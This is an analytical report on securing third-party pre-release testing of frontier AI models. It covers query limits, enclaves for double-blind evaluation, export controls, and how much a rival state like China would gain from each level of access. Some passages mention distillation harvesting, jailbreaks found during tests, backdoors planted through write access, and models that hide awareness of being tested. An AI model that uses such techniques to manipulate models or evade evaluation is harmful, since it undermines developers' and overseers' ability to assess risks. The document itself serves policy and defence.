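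A limit on queries reduces how much text a rival can collect. If the limit is too low, it weakens the hardest tests most. The 500-task test estimated earlier needs 100 million tokens, and ten attempts at a cyber range may need a billion more. A total limit of 200 million tokens would cover the 500 tasks and one full attempt at the range. If scores are still rising when the tokens run out, the limit was too low.

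The developer can also limit queries to an agreed purpose. Hurel and colleagues suggest using connections that accept only the agreed type of task and reviewing query patterns. Thousands of unrelated questions would suggest harvesting, as would asking the model to explain finished answers step by step, as DeepSeek asked Claude to do. But a strict topic filter would also block testers from following up on a surprising result.

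### How long the test lasts and how close to release

A short test leaves less time to harvest outputs or search for software flaws, but also less time to find new jailbreaks and repeat failed tests. If the results are still changing on the last day, the test was probably too short. Starting late shortens the evaluator's head start but leaves the developer less time for repairs, so a weakness that testers report may still be exploitable on launch day. A rival that moves its own launch to just before the planned date may have learned the date from a leak, or the timing may be a coincidence.

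Evaluators can use a short testing window better if they first build and debug their tools on the developer's previous model, though they learn nothing about the new model from doing so.

Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, hardware security keys and a search for dormant accounts when the test ends. They cite an attack reported in August 2025. The attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to take large volumes of customer data. Automatic expiry hardly hinders an honest evaluator if the developer can extend access when a test overruns. Any query after access was due to end would show that the control had failed.

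### People, records and reports

Excluding engineers from competing laboratories limits the spread of know-how, but those engineers may be the best testers available. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws on the "clean teams" used in company mergers, which see both companies' secrets and pass on only approved conclusions. In a model test, a clean team could examine the most sensitive material while other specialists design tasks and review results without seeing it. Its members could also agree not to work for a competing developer for a year. If a competitor hired a member within that year, the breach might be noticed, but secrets shared in a private conversation would leave no trace.

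Hurel and colleagues propose a strict ban on "distillation-style" data logging during the evaluation. An evaluator has to record answers to grade them, so the contract needs to define what the ban covers. It could let the evaluator record answers to agreed tasks for grading, forbid their use in training and set a date for deleting them. The developer can't verify deletion on the evaluator's machines, but it can delete the records itself if the evaluator can work only on the developer's machines and can't export files.

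Deleting transcripts early makes mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic found three security incidents by searching old transcripts, which it could not have done if it had deleted them. The developer could instead store encrypted transcripts for a year and require both its own key and the evaluator's to open them. One sign of a leak would be a rival's model repeating answers that the tested model had invented to obscure questions.

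Sending the report to fewer people reduces the risk of a leak, but some people who could repair vulnerable systems may not get the warning. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to disclose dangerous capabilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours. Evaluators can report jailbreaks the same way, while telling officials how severe they are and giving the public a summary. Wording each person's copy of the report slightly differently can help trace a leak if a newspaper quotes from it.

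### The evaluator's own secrets

A developer that logs queries can read the evaluator's questions, and future models may train on them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models. Leaked questions can make a later model look more capable than it is, or safer than it is if it has learned what testers want to see.

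A government's questions may also reveal sensitive information. Detailed questions about one type of industrial controller would suggest that the government relies on it, fears an attack on it or wants to attack it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly.

Keeping test questions secret conflicts with the query reviews that Hurel and colleagues recommend, because a developer has to read the questions to notice harvesting. Counting tokens without reading them would catch a very large harvest but not a small, well-chosen one. The two sides could appoint a few developer employees with security clearance to read the questions, but those employees would then know both sides' secrets.

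### Running the test inside secure hardware

Confidential computing can keep each side's material hidden from the other. Trask and colleagues describe a test inside an enclave, the sealed-off area where the chip decrypts data:

1. One side starts the enclave, usually on a cloud provider's machine. The chip creates a new encryption key, which it will destroy at shutdown.
2. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. It signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. This signed proof of what is running is called attestation.
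3. Both sides compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to run.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in its questions and test code, all encrypted. Each side approves the other's code.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

A filter at the exit can also limit the form and size of the results. If either side wants to hide part of its code, software can check that the hidden part uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out.

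The method depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the users. An early trial by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used GPT-2, a small old model, and public biology questions. The test took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

In August 2026, Google announced a test that protected real secrets on both sides. Google could not see the questions, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The partners included Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government evaluator. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model already on sale, on one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 such chips,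 and Trask and colleagues had yet to extend their system to several machines.

In the pilot, Google did not make all of its code open to inspection, and its own services signed and checked the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust the company whose model they were testing. The evaluators also received the model's answers, which they could have used for distillation. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now slow such tests more than computing costs do.

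*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), would extend the method to a model's internals. It combines an enclave with a standard interface that returns measurements of the model's internal computations but not the weights. A controlled exit for data is meant to limit how much a tester could extract.

A limit on how much data can leave the test environment protects a model's weights well, its outputs less well and ideas hardly at all. A limit of 100 megabytes would let out at most 0.01% of a one-terabyte model, but it would also let out 25 million tokens of text, or many copies of a good jailbreak.

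The ICML proposal says that the secure hardware is ready for production but that developers still have to build and test the measuring interface. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports trials of a similar design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. On GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, encryption added about 7% to the running time in normal use and 33% when software was recording activations. The recording software itself slowed the model much more. In another configuration, work that took 0.49 seconds in the enclave took 2.17 seconds with recording, so a tester would get less than a quarter as much done in the same time. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for the company that supplied the enclaves, think better software could recover some of the lost speed.

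*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more cautious about the hardware, saying that it is unclear how well current systems resist attack and that secure evaluations might need new chips. Hardware that keeps out a curious cloud employee may not stop a state that can take the machine apart, so the developer should not put the enclave in a hostile evaluator's building. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

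### Export rules on access to models

Governments can also prohibit access that a developer wants to give. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered that no foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models without a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated use through an API as an export. A foreign government's testers would therefore have needed a licence even to send questions to a model in the United States.

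The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It could not separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, according to the German broadcaster DW.

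The order's legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

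On 15 November, the department's export-control bureau announced an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers (BIS, 2026). The announcement does not settle whether access to a model is an export.

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 16 October that would cover deploying restricted Chinese models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. If the final rule keeps that distinction, a foreign evaluator could query an unreleased Chinese model on servers in China without an export licence. Putting a restricted model on the evaluator's own machines, or in an enclave in a third country, would probably require one.

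American-style export rules could keep a rival state out of a test, but they would also exclude allied testers who might find weaknesses. A rival could try to get around the rules through an American intermediary, much as Chinese laboratories used resellers to reach Claude. A warning sign would be an approved account sending queries that don't match its owner's work.

### A specification for a two-week test

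Suppose an allied government wants to measure the hacking ability of an unreleased model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. The developer trusts the government's intentions but worries about leaks. The test would run on ordinary servers, because no one has shown that an enclave works for a test this large and complex.

| Choice | Terms | What could still leave |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The planned release version, and a copy without safeguards against hacking; fine-tuning on up to 100 examples | Knowledge of how to draw out hacking ability |
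| Location | Developer's servers, with a copy of the practice network and no internet | Anything a tester smuggles out |
| View | Answers and chain of thought on screen; no logits or activations | Photographs and notes |
| Queries | 1.1 billion tokens, for 5,000 short attempts and ten at the cyber range | Knowledge of which approaches worked |
| Time | Ten business days, starting 15 before launch; credentials expire on the last evening | The launch date, three weeks early |
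| People | Twelve named, vetted testers; no work for other AI developers for a year | Know-how, after the year ends |
| Records | Scores and 200 excerpts of up to 500 words; developer keeps encrypted transcripts for a year, and both sides' keys are needed to open them | The excerpts |
| Report | Jailbreaks to the developer within 24 hours; full results to 20 named officials; public summary after launch | The results, if an official leaks them |

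The developer counts tokens automatically, but two named employees may read the questions if the pattern of use looks wrong, so the evaluator leaves out its classified questions. The testers prepare their tools on the previous model. Five business days remain after the test for repairs.

The scores take up about one megabyte and the excerpts about 0.6, so an exit limit of 5 megabytes leaves room for the report. This limit is only 0.0005% of the size of the weights, but at four bytes per token it would allow 1.25 million tokens out, or about 62 complete solutions of 20,000 tokens each. The filter therefore has to check the format and length of every file as well as the total size, because otherwise a tester could disguise solutions as scores.

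Without access to activations, testers may not notice if the model suspects it is being tested but never writes that down. The ten-day limit is too short for most studies with human volunteers, and the results don't cover biological weapons. If the main concern were deception, the developer could let testers probe the activations and allow fewer hacking attempts.

All twelve testers will know roughly how capable the model is, and some will remember how it got through the practice network or which argument defeated its safeguards, even if the developer deletes the files and closes the accounts. Years after the test, a tester could still describe a jailbreak to a colleague in a few sentences.

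## How much each level of access would help a rival state

A developer has most to fear from an evaluator whose government wants its own AI companies to catch up. China is the obvious case, because its developers are American developers' closest competitors. Suppose a Chinese government institute tests an unreleased American model, and everything its testers learn reaches the Chinese government and Chinese laboratories.

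### What China can learn without a test

Developers publish many of their own test results, and AISI publishes much of its method. Laboratories can also work out how to copy a breakthrough once they know it exists. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power.

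Once a company sells access to a model, Chinese companies can query it through resellers, as they did in the distillation campaigns. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, though most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Outsiders know least about espionage. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet protect its weights against the most capable states, so China may be able to steal some secrets, or even a whole model, without taking part in pre-release testing.

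### How far behind Chinese models are

Most knowledge from a test stays useful to China only while its models lag behind the American one, because its laboratories have little left to learn from that model once they have an equally good one.

Epoch AI finds an average lag of seven months since 2023 on the Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. AISI estimated the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls, a chip industry that is still maturing and the crackdown on distillation.

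Chinese state media describe a much narrower gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% of performance, the lowest on record. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Tao, 2026) reports a similar figure from Stanford University's AI Index, which gave the best American model a 2.7% lead in the Arena ratings in March. Arena asks people to choose between two models' answers and turns their votes into ratings. If the leader has about 1,500 points, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and people prefer its answer about 56% of the time. But the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing any of the predicted votes, so nobody can convert such a percentage into a lead in months.

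The lag also depends on the task and on who chooses the tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published with it in July, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. GPT-5.6 had gone on general sale only a week earlier. Yet K3 trailed the leading American models in hacking. CAISI (2026) also placed GLM-5.2 behind the American frontier, though it called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable model with downloadable weights at its release. Seven months is a reasonable working figure for general ability, as long as readers keep the range in mind.

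Chinese laboratories also need computing power to use what they learn. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Even a laboratory that knew at once how to copy a new method would need perhaps three months for a training run. If it learned the method three weeks before the American launch, its own model would be ready about ten weeks after that launch, instead of the 13 weeks if it learned the method at launch.

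Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power needed severalfold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. The evidence is patchy, and the saving varies greatly between benchmarks. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so information that lets them skip experiments would be especially valuable.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

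Hurel and colleagues' framework, which the British think tank RUSI published in May 2026, rates how much each kind of access would contribute to each kind of attack. These are the ratings that bear most directly on a rival's gain:

| Access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreaks | Weaponisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | N/A | High | Medium |
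| Reading internals | High | Medium | N/A | Medium | Medium |
| Writing to internals | Medium | N/A | High | High | High |
| Training data | N/A | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Internal test results | N/A | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that access. A medium rating means the access helps noticeably, and a low rating means it contributes little or only indirectly. Querying gets a medium rating for "theft" because that category includes distillation. Reading internals gets a high rating because Hurel and colleagues include reading the weights themselves in this level of access. An interface that returns only activations would deserve a lower rating.

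Hurel and colleagues consider write access the most dangerous kind overall. Someone who can change a model can poison it, remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. This could do great damage if the altered model reached the public. But sabotaging a model doesn't reveal how the developer built it, and Hurel and colleagues mark reconstruction as not applicable to write access. In hosted fine-tuning, the tester's altered version stays separate from the one the developer will release.

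A rival that wants to build its own models would learn more from the training data than from fine-tuning access, because training data is the only kind of access rated high for reconstruction. A developer that used the matrix to rank rivals' likely gains could therefore guard its fine-tuning service closely while handing over a document that would help a rival far more.

The ratings also do not subtract what a rival could learn anyway. Querying gets a high rating for jailbreaks, for example, although any customer can look for jailbreaks after launch. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to revision, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The project drew on 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, and had Google's support.

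The framework also covers only private evaluators and independent researchers. A state has more staff and computing power than an evaluation company and less to fear from breaking a contract, so some of the medium ratings may be too low for a state.

### Final answers with safeguards on

Under the most restricted offer considered here, the Chinese institute gets access three weeks before release. It sends questions to the developer's servers and sees only final answers from the version that customers will get. The developer limits the institute to 100 million tokens, the amount estimated earlier for the 500-task test.

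The testers would learn how good the model is at ordinary work and roughly when it will launch. Chinese companies could move their own launches or cut prices in response, but they could not train a new model in time. The testers would learn much less about dangerous abilities, because the model would refuse many of the relevant tasks.

The answers would be of little use as training data, because they would be a thousandth of what MiniMax may have collected and similar answers would be on sale within three weeks. A jailbreak that the testers kept secret would save China's specialists perhaps a day or two of work after launch.

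Even if all this moved Chinese work forward by the full three weeks, an average lag of 30 weeks would shrink only to 27. The real effect would be much smaller, because a sample of a finished model's answers does not shorten a training run.

### A helpful-only model with chain of thought and fine-tuning

Suppose instead that the institute can use a version that does not refuse requests, read its full chain of thought and fine-tune it on the developer's servers. The institute would then learn what the model can do in hacking or biology, which the launch would not reveal. For hacking, the head start might last four to seven months, until China's own models reached the same level. The Chinese government could use that time to repair its networks.

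The reasoning would also be better training material than final answers. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models. A single server generating 5,000 tokens per second would produce 9 billion in three weeks. The two-week test specified earlier has a limit of 1.1 billion tokens, so the institute could collect about a quarter of the R1 amount. The material would help mainly with tasks that Chinese models always fail.

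China might gain more from using the model than from studying it. In the earlier example, 2,000 searches found ten serious software flaws, at a hypothetical success rate of one in 200. Cutting off internet access would not prevent such searches, because testers could load the software they wanted to attack onto the practice machines.

A query limit would help much more. If each search used 50 million tokens, a limit of 1.1 billion tokens would allow only 22 searches, which together would have about a 10% chance of finding even one such flaw. The institute could save tokens by choosing easier targets, so the developer would still need to review how the institute used its tokens.

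Testers might learn less about safeguards from a helpful-only model than from the customer version, because the helpful-only model has no refusals to get around. If the developer supplied both versions, testers could learn more by comparing them. The institute would lose its fine-tuned version when access ended.

### A copy of the weights

Handing over the weights removes all these limits, and the head start lasts until China has an equally good model of its own. That is three weeks plus the average lag of seven months, or about 33 weeks. It would be about 20 weeks with the shortest lag since 2023 and about 64 weeks with the longest.

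Chinese laboratories could also train the copy further. A 33-week head start would be long enough for two three-month training runs, with some time left to prepare.

China would not learn from a frontier model's weights how to build the next one, and a shortage of chips would keep it from selling the current model to a mass market.

A rival state gains somewhat less from being given a model's weights if it might have stolen them anyway. If China had a 20% chance of stealing them, for example, giving it the weights would help it about 80% as much as if it had no chance. The 20% figure is only illustrative, but the chance of theft would have to be close to 100% before handing over the weights did little harm to the developer's country.

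### The three offers compared

The table gives a judgement of how much China would gain beyond the baseline, followed by the likely head start. It assumes limits of 100 million tokens for final answers and 1.1 billion for the helpful-only model.

| What China learns or obtains | Final answers, safeguards on | Helpful-only model, chain of thought, fine-tuning | Copy of the weights | Ability to use it |
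|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ability and launch date | Small; three weeks | Small; three weeks | Small; three weeks | Good for timing launches; too late for retraining |
| Dangerous abilities | Very small; refusals hide many | Moderate; four to seven months for hacking | Moderate; four to seven months for hacking | Good, for defence and planning |
| Outputs for training | Very small; three weeks | Moderate in areas where Chinese models fail; months | Large; about 33 weeks | Partial; needs chips and skilled engineers |
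| Elicitation skill | Very small; three weeks | Small; weeks to months | Small; weeks to months | Good where the same methods suit Chinese models |
| Safeguard weaknesses | Small; a day or two | Small, unless the customer version is included | Moderate; until the developer changes the model or its filters | Good, against the public product |
| Use of the model | Small; three weeks | Moderate; flaws last until repaired | Very large; about 33 weeks | Good for government, poor for a mass market |
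| Architecture and training methods | Very small; three weeks | Very small; weeks | Moderate for architecture, small for methods; months | Partial; China already has working designs |
| Overall | Small | Moderate; large without a query limit | Very large | |

None of the three offers includes training documents or long conversations with the developer's engineers. Adding either to the most restricted offer could make it more useful to a Chinese laboratory than the helpful-only model, because it might save the laboratory months of experiments.

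### If less of it reaches Chinese laboratories

So far we have assumed that the institute passes on everything. Suppose instead that it tries to keep its promises, and that each of twelve testers has an independent 5% chance of passing something on. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. One tester is enough to reveal a launch date or the existence of a new ability, or to leak the weights if that person can copy them.

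A billion tokens of reasoning are harder to leak because someone has to export them. An honest institute therefore lowers the risk of helpful-only access the most. Its testers would have no reason to harvest outputs or search for flaws in foreign software, and they could report any dangers they found. Sharing final answers was low-risk from the start, and sharing the weights remains high-risk because a single failure could not be undone.

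The Chinese government might also withhold the results from its own companies, since intelligence services that found a flaw in foreign software would want few people to know about it. Chinese laboratories would then get no training data, which could partly reassure a developer worried mainly about commercial competition. The secrecy would not reassure the developer's own government, because the Chinese government could still carry out attacks.

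### If the model is never released

Seeing a model's final answers before release gives a rival state a head start, most of which ends at launch, when Chinese companies can buy the same answers through a reseller. If the model isn't launched, the head start lasts until China builds an equally good one. With a seven-month lag, that is about ten times as long as the head start from seeing the answers three weeks before launch.

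Without an evaluator's access, a rival state might learn little directly about a frontier model, as Anthropic's Mythos models show. The company announced Claude Mythos in April and shared it through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the programme included 150 organisations in 15 countries by July. No Chinese institution was among them, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. The later Mythos 5 was still restricted to approved American users in July.

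| Offer | If released after three weeks | If never released |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers, safeguards on | Small | Moderate |
| Helpful-only model, chain of thought, fine-tuning | Moderate | Moderate to large |
| Copy of the weights | Very large | Very large |

Without a launch, the value of the helpful-only offer to China changes less, because customers never see most of what it includes. The value of the weights changes least, because customers wouldn't receive them even after a launch, though without one China also couldn't buy ordinary use of the model. Some knowledge becomes less useful, because there is no release date to exploit and a secret jailbreak is of little use if China can't reach the model.

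China would learn the most from testing a model that the developer had neither announced nor shared with partners, because even the existence of the model's abilities would be new information.

### The dispute over testing by a rival

Some American officials regard the US lead over China in AI as a safety measure in itself. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI, according to a June report (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). He later described American laboratories' technological lead as the best defence against cyberattacks that use dangerous Chinese models.

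Bessent's argument also applies to model tests, though he was not discussing them. A lead gives defenders time to repair their systems, and even modest information could help China use its scarce computing power better. The United States can't check where that information goes. American and British testers can find many of the same dangers, so a Chinese test would add less to safety than a first outside test would. The US government hesitated for a time even over British access.

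The risk of helping a rival state is a strong argument against giving away the weights or allowing unlimited queries to a helpful-only model. It is a weaker argument against allowing three weeks of access to only the final answers of a model that is about to go on sale, because China would gain little that it could not get anyway.

Others start from dangers that the United States and China share. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that people can misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whichever country built it. He wants the two governments to discuss how to test for extreme risks, including how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave. Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own evaluations of such risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's.

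Singer also thinks neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge, in biology for example, that could increase the risks. He wants American developers to help the government avoid accidentally revealing trade secrets.

The United States might learn something too. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials as saying that talks give it insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. American testers have less need of Chinese cooperation when anyone can download the models, except to see them before release. They would need it more if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, and in April Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving toward doing so.

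Chinese experts have made similar proposals, with conditions. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (aisafetychina, 2026) collects several from May. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises, and warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanging evaluation methods if both sides contribute, but wrote that China would not accept a passive role in reviews that the United States designed alone.

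These proposals concern methods, and none would give Chinese testers an unreleased American model. MacCarthy and Schonander also favour exchanging test methods, but they want access to American models kept off the agenda. They quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls such access "politically radioactive". People who highly value the American lead can still support an exchange of methods. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls to preserve that lead, thinks cooperation on AI safety is possible.

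The access that helps a rival least is also the least useful for managing shared dangers. A Chinese tester who sees only final answers with safeguards on can't establish how much the model would help an attacker if the safeguards were removed. Measuring that may require access to a helpful-only model, which would help a rival much more. If each country tests its own models with methods that both understand, neither has to give the other access to its models, but each must trust the other's results.

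A third country could provide a partial check by running China's questions on an American model and returning only the scores. China would learn early how capable the model is in some areas, but would get no transcripts to train on. It would also have to show its questions to the third country or protect them with secure hardware. Many American developers and officials would probably still object to revealing dangerous-capability scores that they otherwise keep secret.

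### Where the US–China talks stand

The American and Chinese governments tried to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Singer, the United States sent technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. According to aisafetychina, the official Chinese announcement gave no details of its scope, while Bessent said it would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In mid-September, Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" at that weekend's talks, according to Curi and Caputo's *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (2026). Negotiators then discussed AI alongside trade consultations,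 according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

At their Washington summit later that month, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

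On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not propose giving either country access to the other's models.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). AsiaOne's report mentions no agreement on testing. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness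 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have tariff cuts to settle.
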